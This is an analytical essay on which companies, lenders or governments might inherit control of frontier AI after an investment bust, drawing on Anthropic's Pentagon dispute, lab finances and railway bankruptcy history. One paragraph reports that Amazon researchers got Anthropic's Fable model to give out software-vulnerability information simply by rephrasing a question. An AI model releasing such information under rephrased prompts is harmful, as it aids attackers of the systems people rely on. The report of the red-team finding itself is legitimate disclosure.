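Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense is the nearest thing to an experiment on what a lab can lose by keeping a safety commitment. The department wanted to use Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused to allow its use for autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance inside the United States, according to the newsletter essay *AI, at a Crossroads*. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued an ultimatum with a $200 million contract at stake, according to *The Filing*, by the blogger thesythesis.ai. Anthropic held its position. The administration then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it has rarely used against an American company, and barred Pentagon contractors from using Claude.

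Anthropic's legal challenges have had mixed results, partly because the government had acted under two separate laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported that month, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

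The appeals court's reasoning is awkward for any safety-committed lab. A company that keeps the power to restrict its model can promise to prevent misuse, but the court treated that power as grounds for excluding the company from military work.

The direct cost was small, because the contract was worth roughly one day of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, which averaged about $185 million a day. The ban on contractors probably cost more, since they include some of the largest engineering companies in the country, but nobody outside the company can say how much. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first quarter and the third, which would hide even a large loss. The dispute also brought publicity, and *AI, at a Crossroads* lists it first among three events that established how much the company matters.

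Anthropic refused its own government and remained the leading seller of AI to businesses, which is decent evidence that a lab can survive a commitment of this size. But the dispute concerned only two uses of a model already on sale. Withholding a whole model or stopping a training run would give up far more revenue, and the dispute is weak evidence of whether Anthropic could afford that. A lab short of cash would also have found $200 million harder to refuse.

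The US government caused Anthropic a second problem in June, for nearly the opposite reason. Fortune (2026) described media reports that Amazon researchers had got Fable to give out information on software vulnerabilities just by rephrasing a question. They took the finding to the White House, and export controls on the model followed. Amazon part-owns Anthropic and sells competing models, so some analysts suspected its motives. Whatever those motives were, weak safeguards hurt Anthropic, which is a better argument for the commercial value of safety than most that its supporters make.

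### The objections about money

Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss is the easiest objection to answer, since it was only about 3% of revenue. By Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year, and it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

Anthropic's commitments are a bigger worry. The $895.4 billion total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated payments for computing power, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), which brings the full bill to more than $1 trillion. With the proceeds from its listing, Anthropic can cover the first year's bills nearly four times over, so the doubt is whether it can pay the later ones.

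Whether Anthropic could pay those bills depends on the kind of bust. If investors stop funding AI while customers keep buying it, Anthropic is well placed, because its unlisted rivals would run short of money first. If customers cut their spending, Anthropic's revenue would stall while its bills still came due. Its size would make matters worse, because it would have larger commitments to get out of than a lab that had promised less.

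To the extent that Anthropic's growth rests on Google's lease guarantees, it partly depends on a competitor. Developers of AI data centres borrow heavily to build, and their lenders want a tenant that is certain to pay the rent. In August 2025 TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner that moved into AI data centres, announced that Google would guarantee about $3.2 billion of lease obligations of its tenant Fluidstack, a young cloud company that also builds data centres for Anthropic. In return Google received warrants (rights to buy shares) that could give it about 14% of TeraWulf. If the tenant can't pay, Google has to, and it would presumably then want the space for itself. The November listing should make lenders more willing to rely on Anthropic's own promise to pay.

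### Public shareholders

Before the listing, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* suggested that Anthropic would probably have to choose between favouring its shareholders and adopting a share structure that limits their votes. Anthropic chose to limit their votes. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. A trust and the founders hold most of the voting power, so ordinary shareholders cannot vote down a costly safety decision.

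Shareholders can sell, though, and a low share price would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money and to keep staff who are paid partly in shares. At an event for investors shortly before the listing, Amodei told Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, "We're very paranoid" about safety (AFP's *Anthropic CEO sells investors on safety, 'no jerks' culture* (2026)). Mowshowitz, however, thought the prospectus played down both the danger from AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices to reduce it. He also concluded from it that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. In his essays, Amodei gives the same process as a main reason for slowing down.

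Investors who bought on the strength of the prospectus did not agree to large sacrifices, though a company may well describe itself more blandly to a securities regulator than in an essay. The pressure began before they invested. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic removed its commitment to pause from its safety framework in February 2026, the same month private investors valued it at $380 billion.

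### Which other labs might count

Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, has had a published safety framework since 2024, so it could qualify as safety-committed through its written rules, but it has no separate control structure to back them up. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for more independence from Google, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. If DeepMind does count as safety-committed, this view partly overlaps with the hyperscaler view, and Pejic's two finalists would both be safety-committed labs. The case for DeepMind would be that Google's other income lets it be more patient than a lab that depends on repeated funding rounds.

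OpenAI has a framework too, and a non-profit foundation with power over its board. When Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "a great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Reece (2026), a software developer who prefers OpenAI's coding tools, quotes the exchange in *Pacing the frontier* and thinks OpenAI is best placed to bring the benefits of AI to the most people. That argument is more about how many people OpenAI can reach than about its restraint. Altman's reply is still a fairly good example of the Race to the Top, although OpenAI had just had the Hugging Face incident and needed to reassure people regardless of what Anthropic did.

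If all three labs count as safety-committed, the view is easy to confirm, since together they already receive 95% of business API spending in Menlo's data. A stricter test is whether a lab will slow down when its rivals do not. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic will bring in the evaluators on its own but will carry out the rest of its "pacing" plan only if the industry joins in. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international deal. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

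## The view that neither group would end up in control

Some people who expect a shakeout think that companies or governments outside both groups would do best. They point to companies such as SpaceX that earn money outside AI, the chipmakers and lenders that financed the data centres, developers of open-weight models (many of them Chinese), and governments. These could all gain at once, since one might take the data centres while another took the customers. Much of the writing about them concerns data centres and investments, and it is often unclear how far the arguments apply to the models themselves.

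### Buyers with money from outside AI

On 25 October 2026 Elon Musk wrote on X that lenders had "almost entirely shut off" money to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. He predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among the more than 200 neoclouds. *Elon Musk says SpaceX has raised $40bn in debt to buy AI chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the post in full. Musk wrote that SpaceX had just borrowed $40 billion for chips, and credited its investment-grade rating and its income from rocket launches and Starlink, its satellite internet service. The chips are due in the first half of 2027. *Elon Musk predicts neocloud shakeout as credit for AI infrastructure dries up* (Wheatley, 2026) links the loan to an earlier Financial Times report of a $40 billion package led by the investment firm Apollo.

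Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, a post on a personal blog, convincingly explains why lenders care so much about satellites. When demand for computing power falls, a neocloud's revenue, its customers' finances and the resale value of its chips all get worse together, so the lender has no second source of repayment. Starlink subscribers, by contrast, keep paying whatever happens to chip prices. Insurance rules add to the effect. Life insurers, the main lenders in private data centre deals, must hold about nine times as much capital against a bond rated single-B as against one rated A−, so a borrower that drops below investment grade loses much of the long-term money available.

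Feeley illustrates the danger with an imaginary owner that borrowed $700 million against $1 billion of chips. Rents for Nvidia's H100 chip fell about 57% between the second half of 2023 and October 2025. If the resale value fell as much, the chips would be worth $430 million. The example is close to a worst case, because it leaves out any repayments and chip rents held up better in 2026.

Feeley expects investment-grade companies, hyperscalers and state-linked investors to buy data centres that already have power for a fraction of what they cost to build. These buyers would mostly want the sites. American power projects finished in 2025 took a median of 61 months from requesting a grid connection to starting operation, and buying a powered site avoids most of that wait.

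SpaceX is an awkward example of such a buyer because Musk has denied any such plans. "SpaceX is not buying any neoclouds. Pointless," he wrote, according to MarketWatch's *Musk says SpaceX landed a $40 billion debt deal* (2026). EconoTimes' *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Says SpaceX Won’t Buy Distressed Neocloud Firms* (2026) notes that this does not rule out all acquisitions. SpaceX could also buy a bankrupt neocloud's sites without buying the company.

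SpaceX also depends on AI more than Musk's post implies. AI supplied $7.56 billion of its $14.58 billion revenue in the third quarter, or just over half. Much of the AI business is renting out computing power, and The Information's *How SpaceX's AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm* reports that the company held talks over the summer about leasing capacity to Microsoft. In a bust caused by weak demand, SpaceX would have the same problem as the neoclouds, though it also has about $7 billion a quarter in other revenue. The new loan equals almost six quarters of that other revenue. Its spending is also growing. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX closes $40 billion debt financing for GPUs* put its additional capital spending in the fourth quarter at up to $40 billion.

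Musk competes with the neoclouds, so he benefits if lenders avoid them, but others expect much the same. The research company Gartner forecasts that more than 80% of neoclouds will lose their independence by 2030. The lenders' test is a bigger problem for this version, because it favours the hyperscalers over SpaceX. Microsoft and Alphabet have far more income from outside AI. This version mostly supports the hyperscaler view and adds SpaceX, which already trains its own frontier models, as another contender.

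### Nvidia and the lenders

Nvidia has promised to cover some of the industry's bills if its customers can't. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compared the chipmaker to a central bank. Parekh's (2026) breakdown of the total in *AI* shows that, as of its July quarter, Nvidia had disclosed up to $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments, such as promises to pay landlords if tenants default and to buy unused capacity. It had also invested, or agreed to invest, more than $7 billion directly in AI cloud companies.

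Nvidia's motive is fairly clearly to find other customers, because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta buy its chips while designing their own. In the July quarter, customers other than the hyperscalers bought about $40 billion of its data centre products, or 45% of the total.

The headline figure is partly misleading because most of the support seems to be for OpenAI. In August Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion for the PORTS-Pike campus in Ohio, which the developer SB Energy is building and OpenAI will lease for 20 years. In return, OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment there, with limited exceptions. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said its lease guarantees for other AI cloud partners were at most $3.5 billion at the time, as quoted by Jon Peddie Research. International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026) reports that the ceiling on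 all guarantees had risen to $118 billion by November, which leaves about $13 billion for everyone except OpenAI.

Nvidia owes nothing on its guarantees unless a partner defaults, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reports that it had paid nothing by October 25. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) reports that the OpenAI guarantee starts only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way. If OpenAI ran out of money before then, Nvidia would owe far less than $105 billion, and less of the campus would exist for anyone to take over.

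Kress told analysts in August that the risk was limited, because Nvidia could send its chips to other customers and the commitments would not all come due at once. Even the full $118 billion is less than two quarters of profit at Nvidia's latest rate of about $65 billion a quarter. This defence is sound if one customer fails for reasons of its own, but weaker if demand for AI falls, because the customers who might take the spare chips would also be cutting back and Nvidia's own profit would shrink.

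Nvidia may have to hold some data centres. It has signed leases of roughly 15 years, starting between 2027 and 2029, that it expects to reassign to other companies. If no company took them over, Nvidia would have to keep paying the rent and would control the space. It also influences which neoclouds survive. Firmus, an Australian neocloud, dropped its stock market listing in October, and Parekh reports that Nvidia then held talks about investing hundreds of millions of dollars in it. It is unclear how long Nvidia will keep financing neoclouds. Jensen Huang, the chief executive who expanded its role as a financier, lost his job in November, and Kress, now interim chief executive, says the company will be selective.

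Other lenders are harder to trace. Private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system, and life insurers hold most of the loans behind AI data centres. Banks had promised private credit funds about $445 billion by mid-2025, for all their lending and not only AI. Lenders that can seize chips or buildings have little use for them, so they would sell them or hire an operator. The amount lenders would receive depends on their contracts and the market for used chips.

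Lenders would therefore probably hold assets for a time without controlling frontier AI. A fund that repossesses a data centre doesn't acquire the models of the lab that rented it. Nvidia could end up with more influence than the lenders because it can decide which firms to support and supply with chips, but this would give it more power to choose which firms take over than to run a lab itself.

### Open-weight models and Chinese developers

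In *The AI-Bubble's Most Likely Endgame Looks to Be Not Apocalypse* (2025), Brad DeLong, an economic historian at Berkeley, argued that there might be little left to control. He predicted that proprietary language models would be "lousy businesses" because they cost a lot to run and rivals quickly copy their advances. He wrote that Google, Facebook and Amazon were spending to protect their profits in search, social media and shopping, and would offer AI nearly free to stop others from using it to attack those businesses. He compared the labs to Netscape, the 1990s browser company that could not survive once Microsoft gave away a browser with Windows. He expected that the data centres, better power grids and open-source code would remain after a crash, and that the gains would spread widely.

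Two parts of DeLong's argument have held up poorly. Businesses did pay for proprietary models in 2026, enough to give Anthropic $17 billion of revenue in one quarter. DeLong also expected a mild ending only if investors financed the boom mostly with shares and venture capital, but debt now funds nearly a third of capital spending at the largest cloud companies. Companies issued roughly $80 billion of data centre bonds in 2026, and Feeley puts the share rated below investment grade at 46%, up from 24% in 2025. A crash would therefore spread losses through the credit system, which DeLong's condition excluded. His point about incumbents may still hold, but it implies that Google and Amazon keep their customers, as the hyperscaler view does.

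Chatham House, a London foreign policy institute, thinks China would gain. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues as follows:

1. American labs that lose their funding raise prices, cut staff and retreat to wealthy customers and defence contracts.
2. Chinese developers keep going, because their money comes from a mixture of state investment, subsidies and private capital, and because they favour smaller and cheaper open-source models.
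3. Developing countries adopt the Chinese models, often as part of wider Chinese infrastructure projects.
4. Each further system that a country builds on them makes switching more expensive, so the dependence lasts.

The article also wrongly assumed that language models were reaching a performance plateau; they improved quickly through 2026. The argument does not depend on a plateau, though, because a loss of funding would be enough to set off the first step.

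In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the strongest American models. If a bust led the American labs to stop training for a year, they could lose their lead, and customers who now pay extra for the strongest model would have less reason to. For now, open-weight models account for only a small share of business spending.

Some Chinese developers have much safer funding than others. Alibaba can pay for its models with income from online retail and cloud services, much as Google pays for Gemini with advertising revenue. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Moonshot relies on outside investors and could run short of money like an American start-up, especially if a crash in American AI shares also frightened investors in Asia. State support might cover the gap, but Chatham House describes the mix of funding in general terms and doesn't show that any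 particular lab would survive.

Access to chips is the main obstacle for Chinese developers. President Trump had just said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers when Chatham House wrote in December 2025. Nvidia's latest forecast still assumes no sales of data centre computing chips to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a digest of the company's regulatory filing. An American bust would leave many chips unsold, but export controls could keep them out of China. Chatham House thought Washington might tighten the controls in that situation, though it expected smuggling to weaken them.

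The same filing announced that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for downloading open-weight models. Open weights could therefore spread widely while one American chipmaker ran their main distribution site. Nvidia would gain influence over which models are easy to get, though developers could publish elsewhere and Nvidia would have little power over copies that people already have.

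### Governments

A government could gain control of a lab by buying from it, restricting its exports, or owning it. The Pentagon awarded defence contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2025, and Chatham House expects labs to rely on such work if civilian sales disappoint, because government spending is dependable.

How much control this gives depends on how badly the lab needs the money. Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon's terms partly because the contract was a small share of its revenue. A lab that had lost most of its commercial customers would probably have accepted. A bust that left the labs short of money would therefore give the Pentagon more influence over their rules, even if it bought nothing.

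A government needs no money to impose export rules. The US government used them against Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026, and it can restrict chips the same way. Such rules let a government block a sale or a release, but not decide which model a lab trains next.

State ownership would go furthest, and it has a recent precedent. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel, a struggling chipmaker, mostly by converting grants it had already promised into shares. The Vanderbilt proposal for a public cloud would extend state ownership to data centres. Feeley expects some public body to decide eventually that a powered data centre is "too strategic to go dark". The buyer might also be a foreign state. After the telecoms bust, a company linked to the government of Singapore bought control of Global Crossing, a bankrupt operator of undersea cables.

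In *Who Wins AI?* (2026), Maximilian Gahntz, a senior fellow at Mozilla, argues that governments should use their position as customers and funders without taking over the industry. He proposes that they require AI services to work with one another, make it cheaper to change cloud providers, buy from alternatives to the largest companies, and attach conditions to public spending on AI. These measures would affect which companies survive.

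The practical objection is that a state can buy data centres quickly, but it would need researchers to run a frontier lab, and many of them could earn more elsewhere. Contracts and export rules are much easier to use, so governments are more likely to gain influence over private labs than to replace them. It is also unclear whether they would push labs towards fewer restrictions or more. In 2026 the US government pressed Anthropic to loosen its limits on military use and, within a few months, restricted one of its models because the safeguards were too weak.

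### Which conditions favour which heir

Gahntz sorts possible futures by whether models become interchangeable and by how much capital it takes to build a competitive one. He doesn't write about inheritance from failed labs, so the last column below is an inference from his descriptions.

| Scenario | Models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Who gains, according to Gahntz | Likely heirs after a shakeout |
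|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Application developers and companies with distribution | Open-weight developers, including Chinese ones; hyperscalers keep the infrastructure |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Owners of infrastructure | Hyperscalers, perhaps SpaceX |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only general-purpose ones | Low | Companies with their own data and deep ties to an industry | Many specialised firms |
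| Big AI | No | High | Frontier labs and large technology companies | Anthropic, Google and other hyperscalers |

The hyperscaler view is strong in both scenarios where capital needs are high, and remains plausible in the others. The view that safety-committed labs would win needs Big AI, or something near it, because a lab must earn enough from its models to pay for the next one. Gahntz points out that only Big AI justifies the labs' present valuations. If models were equally good, customers might pick the most trustworthy supplier, but competition on price would leave that supplier little money for safety work.

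In late 2026 the market looks most like Big AI, with the hyperscalers spending more than $210 billion in one quarter and businesses paying a premium for the strongest models. OpenAI's price cuts are a small sign of movement towards Brent Crude AI. The effect of a bust would depend a good deal on whether Google and the other hyperscalers kept building through it. If nobody could raise money for larger training runs, the strongest models would stop pulling ahead and cheap second-hand chips would help newcomers, which would move the market towards Generic AI. If the hyperscalers kept spending while everyone else stopped, newcomers would find it harder to enter.

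Gahntz also says that compute and chip providers win in every scenario. That claim needs qualifying for a bust, because neoclouds provide computing power and were the companies closest to failure in October 2026. It fits Nvidia and the hyperscalers better. His scheme also has no axis for governments, which could take a larger role in any of the four scenarios.

### Who could be held to a rule

Suppose a government required every developer to test new models for help with biological weapons and to withhold any that failed. If three companies trained all frontier models, inspectors would have only three companies to check, and each would have a great deal to lose by cheating. But the companies would also have plenty of money to lobby against the rule, and if one of them persuaded regulators to look away, the rule would go unenforced for a large share of frontier models.

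Such a rule is much harder to apply to a spread-out industry. American inspectors have no authority over a laboratory in Hangzhou, and Chatham House expects Chinese and Western governance to diverge further after a bust. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no regulator can recall them. Lenders could end up holding the chips without making any decisions about models. If governments ran the labs, they would be enforcing the rules on their own projects, and no outside authority could make them comply.

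On the other hand, a diffuse outcome depends less on the character of a few owners. If one owner abandoned its safety framework, that would matter less if there were many others. This does not hold for the most dangerous capabilities, because one careless developer is enough to cause great harm.

Regulators might still be able to exert some control through the supply of chips. If Nvidia and a few cloud companies supply most of the computing power in any outcome, a government could require them to check who rents very large numbers of chips and for what. That would reach most developers who train frontier models, whoever owned the models. It would do little about someone running a finished open-weight model on a modest number of machines.

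## Who took over railways, power companies and telecom networks after their busts

The three views disagree partly about who still has money at the bottom of a bust and who can use the assets well. Economists have studied both questions in older industries. Research on fire sales explains why assets can go to rich outsiders, while research on shakeouts finds that experienced companies tend to win. American railways, power companies and telecom networks all went through busts that left expensive infrastructure behind, so its successive owners can be traced.

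### When the best buyer has no cash

Fire sales are most likely in a bust, when the rivals who could make the best use of a failed company's assets are also short of money. In *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity*, Shleifer and Vishny (1992) built a theory in which the risk of such a sale is a hidden cost of debt, and used it to explain why companies in some industries can borrow more than others.

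Suppose a bankrupt company's network would be worth $600 million to a rival, which could join it to its own lines. The rival has heavy debts and can raise only $200 million. An investment group from outside the industry has plenty of cash but would run the network less well, so the network is worth only $250 million to it. At an auction, the rival drops out at $200 million and the outsider wins for slightly more. The bankrupt company's creditors recover about a third of what the network is worth to the rival, and $350 million of potential value is lost for as long as the outsider keeps it.

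In ordinary times a bank would lend the rival the rest of the money, with the network as security. In a bust, banks doubt the network's value too. They may also fear that a new loan to a heavily indebted company would mostly help its older lenders get their money back.

The outsider could later sell the network to the rival. If the rival paid $450 million once lending revived, the outsider would more than double its money and the rival would still gain $150 million. The resale can only happen if the asset is still useful by then, which is more likely for railway track or optical fibre than for AI chips.

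Used aircraft are a good test of Shleifer and Vishny's theory because airlines trade many of them and the models are standard. Todd Pulvino's *Do Asset Fire Sales Exist?* (1998) examined 467 aircraft transactions and found no discount when the industry was growing. In slumps, banks and leasing companies bought planes for 30% less than the average market price, about twice the discount that other airlines got. Pulvino concluded that much of the discount arose because planes went to owners who used them less productively, as the theory predicts.

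Franks, Seth and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing Fire Sale Discounts*, thought that some of the planes sold by distressed airlines were in worse condition. An airline running out of money spends less on maintenance, which buyers can see in the maintenance records but researchers usually can't. To measure quality, Franks and Seth's team compared each plane's later flying hours with those of similar planes in the same buyer's fleet, so that a well-run buyer would not make a bad plane look good. Planes from distressed airlines flew about 10% less and had 9% less remaining life. Adjusting for quality cut the fire-sale discount by about half, to 9%.

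They also found no sign that the planes went to worse airlines. Buyers of distressed planes were as productive and profitable as other buyers, even in recessions. Leasing companies helped by quickly finding new users for planes. The remaining discount was therefore mostly a transfer from a desperate seller to a buyer with more bargaining power.

That weakens the evidence for the theory's more pessimistic half. Outsiders do buy cheaply in a slump, but a specialist may still end up using what they bought. A lender that repossessed AI chips could likewise rent them to a lab. Planes are an easy case, though, because an airline on another continent can buy one and fly it away, while only a few companies want a railway line in a given place.

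### Experienced firms in shakeouts

The economist Steven Klepper spent much of his career studying shakeouts, including many that happened without a shortage of money. *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms* (Klepper and Simons, 1997) covers the American car, tyre, television and penicillin industries, each of which lost most of its producers.

In Klepper's explanation, improving a production process costs about the same for a large firm as for a small one. If a new machine saves $1 per car, it saves $1 million a year for a company that makes a million cars and $10,000 for one that makes ten thousand. Large firms therefore invest more in improvements, their costs fall, and they grow further. Firms that entered early have had more time to become large. As competition pushes prices down, late and small firms leave, and eventually entering is no longer worthwhile for new firms.

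Experience in a neighbouring industry also helps. Klepper and Simons (2000), in *Dominance by birthright*, collected data on every American radio manufacturer and on how long each television maker lasted. The more experienced radio firms were more likely to start making televisions, and those that did innovated more, won larger market shares and survived longer. Former radio producers came to dominate the industry. They also had dealers and familiar brand names, so technical skill was probably only part of their advantage.

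Japanese and other foreign producers later took most of the American television market, and in 1995 Zenith, the last large American-owned television maker, sold control to LG of South Korea. The firms best placed to survive a domestic shakeout were still vulnerable to foreign rivals, which is roughly what Chatham House fears for American AI.

In AI, Klepper's findings support more than one candidate. Google was researching neural networks, the technology behind language models, years before Anthropic or OpenAI existed, and it had search users and cloud customers to sell to. OpenAI and Anthropic entered the large language model market early, and Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. The findings give much less support to Microsoft and Amazon as model developers, and even less to neoclouds and lenders.

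Klepper's mechanism requires a growing market in which firms can invest, while Jovanovic (2006) gives more weight to equipment. He argues that a shakeout happens when an industry first replaces the equipment it installed when it began, and firms that cannot justify buying the new generation leave. He uses this to explain why shakeouts come sooner where technology improves quickly. AI companies replace their chips every few years, so by this reasoning their shakeout should come early.

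Shleifer and Vishny's theory is mainly about who can pay for assets during a bust, while Klepper's is mainly about who can compete once firms can invest again. Both could be right about the same industry at different times, and the histories that follow mostly seem to fit that pattern.

### Railways after 1873 and 1893

American railways grew on borrowed money. The historian Richard White, interviewed in *AI Could Be the Railroad of the 21st Century. Brace Yourself* (Thompson, 2025), says promoters avoided using their own funds and sold bonds to Europeans at a discount. A railway might receive only $75 for each $100 it had to repay, which makes the true interest rate on a 6% bond at least 8%. Many lines ran through areas with little traffic. White attributes the crashes of 1873, the early 1880s and the 1890s largely to the railways.

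The panic of 1873 began when Jay Cooke's bank failed while financing the Northern Pacific, a line from the Great Lakes to the Pacific coast. Competition then hurt the surviving railroads further. Daggett (1908), in *Railroad Reorganization*, describes a price war that began in 1874, when the Pennsylvania Railroad refused to carry the Baltimore & Ohio's cars to New York. The rate for grain from Chicago to New York fell from 60 cents per 100 pounds in December 1873 to 30 cents in March 1875.

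Buyers with cash did well out of the slump. The speculator Jay Gould bought control of the Union Pacific, half of the first transcontinental route, in 1874 after its shares had collapsed. James J. Hill, who ran a freight and steamboat business in Minnesota, wanted the bankrupt St. Paul & Pacific but could not afford it, so he found partners with better connections, including George Stephen, the president of the Bank of Montreal. In 1878 they bought the railway's defaulted bonds from Dutch investors at a steep discount and used them to take over the line, which grew into the Great Northern. Hill was in a similar position to the rival with $200 million in the invented example, and he found someone to lend him the rest.

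The bust of 1893 was much larger. That year the courts took over more than 27,000 miles of railway, according to Daggett, with almost $2 billion of shares and bonds outstanding. The business weekly Bradstreet's, in *Some Results of the Business Year 1893*, put the share of the country's railway mileage in receivership at 24%. A receivership worked roughly as follows:

1. A railway stopped paying its debts, and a federal court appointed a receiver to keep the trains running. The receiver could borrow new money that ranked ahead of the old debts.
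2. Bankers formed committees and persuaded bondholders and shareholders to deposit their securities with them.
3. The court ordered an auction and set a minimum price. The committee was often the only serious bidder, and it paid largely with the bonds it had collected.
4. The committee put the railway into a new company with lower fixed interest payments. The shareholders often had to leave their votes with a few trustees for several years, an arrangement called a voting trust.

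Whoever organised the creditors therefore had the best chance of choosing the next owner. That was often J.P. Morgan, the leading American banker of the time. His firm reorganised the Richmond Terminal, a group of southern lines that failed in 1892, as the Southern Railway in 1894. Morgan and two associates then controlled the company through a voting trust, and ordinary shareholders did not get their votes back until 1914.

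The Union Pacific went into receivership in 1893. Edward Harriman, an executive of the Illinois Central railway, and the bankers Kuhn, Loeb bought it out of receivership. Union Pacific gives the price as $110 million in its company history, and Trains magazine dates the modern railway from this reorganisation in 1897. Harriman already knew how to run a railway, so he counts as a specialist with a financier's money. His group later bought a controlling interest in the Southern Pacific in 1901, but the Supreme Court made the group give it up in 1912.

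Control of the Northern Pacific, which also failed in 1893, took longer to settle. Morgan reorganised it in 1896 with Hill as a large shareholder. Hill's Great Northern, a parallel line, had come through the bust without defaulting. In 1901 Harriman and Kuhn, Loeb tried to buy control of the Northern Pacific on the stock market. Traders who had sold shares they did not own could not find any to deliver, and the price briefly reached $1,000, ten times its level a week earlier. American Heritage describes a truce in which the two banks let these traders settle at $150 a share, and says Harriman really wanted attention to his interests. The rivals then put their shares into one holding company, which the Supreme Court broke up in 1904. Hill's group kept control of the railway.

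By 1906, seven groups controlled about two-thirds of America's 228,000 miles of railway and 85% of its earnings, according to the University of Groningen's *Consolidations*. Morgan, Hill and Harriman led three of them. The Vanderbilt lines and the Pennsylvania, both strong before 1893, had expanded by buying into weaker railways. The other two groups were Gould's heirs and the Rock Island system. Ownership had taken thirteen years to become fairly stable, although Daggett says most of the failed companies had finished their own reorganisations by 1899.

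Large railway operators with money did at least as well as bankers after the busts, although financiers controlled the bankruptcies. Hill and Harriman ran railways, and the Vanderbilt and Pennsylvania groups were operating companies that had stayed solvent. Kshirsagar's account encourages the idea that financiers inherited the railways, but this record gives more support to the hyperscaler view than Wheeler's critics might expect.

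Historians disagree about whether the financiers were good owners. Tufano (1997), in *Business Failure, Judicial Intervention, and Financial Innovation*, argues that their inventions made later defaults less likely. These included voting trusts, bonds that started paying interest only after some years, and securities that paid only when the railway could afford it. Lubben (2004), in *Railroad Receiverships and Modern Bankruptcy Theory*, found that among the largest railways, those that went through receivership between 1890 and the First World War were more than two and a half times as likely to fail after the war as those that did not, and that Morgan's involvement made little difference.

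Both findings can be true. A railway that had failed once probably had worse routes or more debt than one that had not, so it might have failed again even with skilful bankers, and sooner without them. Lubben's own explanation is that receiverships could make only modest changes because the court, unlike a modern Chapter 11 court, couldn't force unwilling creditors to accept a deep cut in what they were owed.

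Lubben has also challenged the idea that Morgan acted to protect bondholders from corporate insiders, which he calls Morgan's own framing (University of Oxford law blog, 2026). In a book published this year, he traces large corporate bankruptcy back to Gould's handling of the Texas and Pacific in 1885, and concludes that insiders have dominated the process ever since, with small shareholders and employees as bystanders. If he is right, large creditors and investors will decide what happens to a failed AI lab, and staff who care about its safety rules will have little say.

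### Penn Central and Conrail

Surviving one bust did not protect a railway from the next. The Pennsylvania and the New York Central, the Vanderbilts' old company, were among the strongest railways of the 1890s. By the 1960s both were losing traffic to trucks, and regulators made it hard for them to raise prices or close unprofitable lines. They merged in February 1968 as Penn Central, which filed for bankruptcy in June 1970, the largest in American history at the time. The Nixon administration had considered guaranteeing a $200 million loan to keep Penn Central running, but gave up when Congress objected.

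"Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity" (Shleifer and Vishny, 1992) argues that the likeliest buyers of a failed firm's assets are often in financial trouble themselves. Much of what followed Penn Central's bankruptcy in 1970 fits this argument. The most obvious buyers were neighbouring railways, but several of them, including the Lehigh Valley, the Reading and the Erie Lackawanna, were also bankrupt by 1972. Federal planners hoped that two healthier railways further south, the Chessie System and the Southern Railway, would buy parts of the network, but those deals collapsed over labour terms. The buyers' lack of money was not the only obstacle, because under the rules of the time the lines would have lost money for almost any owner.

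Congress created Conrail, a company under federal control, to keep freight trains running across the industrial Northeast. Conrail took over Penn Central and several neighbouring bankrupt railways on 1 April 1976, six years after Penn Central failed. It lost money at first but became profitable in 1981, after Congress had loosened the regulation of freight rates and begun relieving the company of its commuter trains. The government spent about $7 billion on Conrail in all.

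In 1985 the Reagan administration agreed to sell the government's 85% stake in Conrail to Norfolk Southern, the successor of Morgan's Southern Railway, for $1.2 billion. Opponents in Congress feared that Norfolk Southern would have too much power over freight in the East. The government instead sold the shares to the public in March 1987 for about $1.65 billion, in what was then the largest stock market listing in American history.

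The independence that Congress had protected lasted twelve years. In 1996 CSX, a railway that had absorbed the Chessie System, offered to buy Conrail. Norfolk Southern made a higher bid, and in 1997 the two agreed to buy it together for about $10 billion. Norfolk Southern took 58% of the company and CSX 42%, and they divided most of the lines between them on 1 June 1999.

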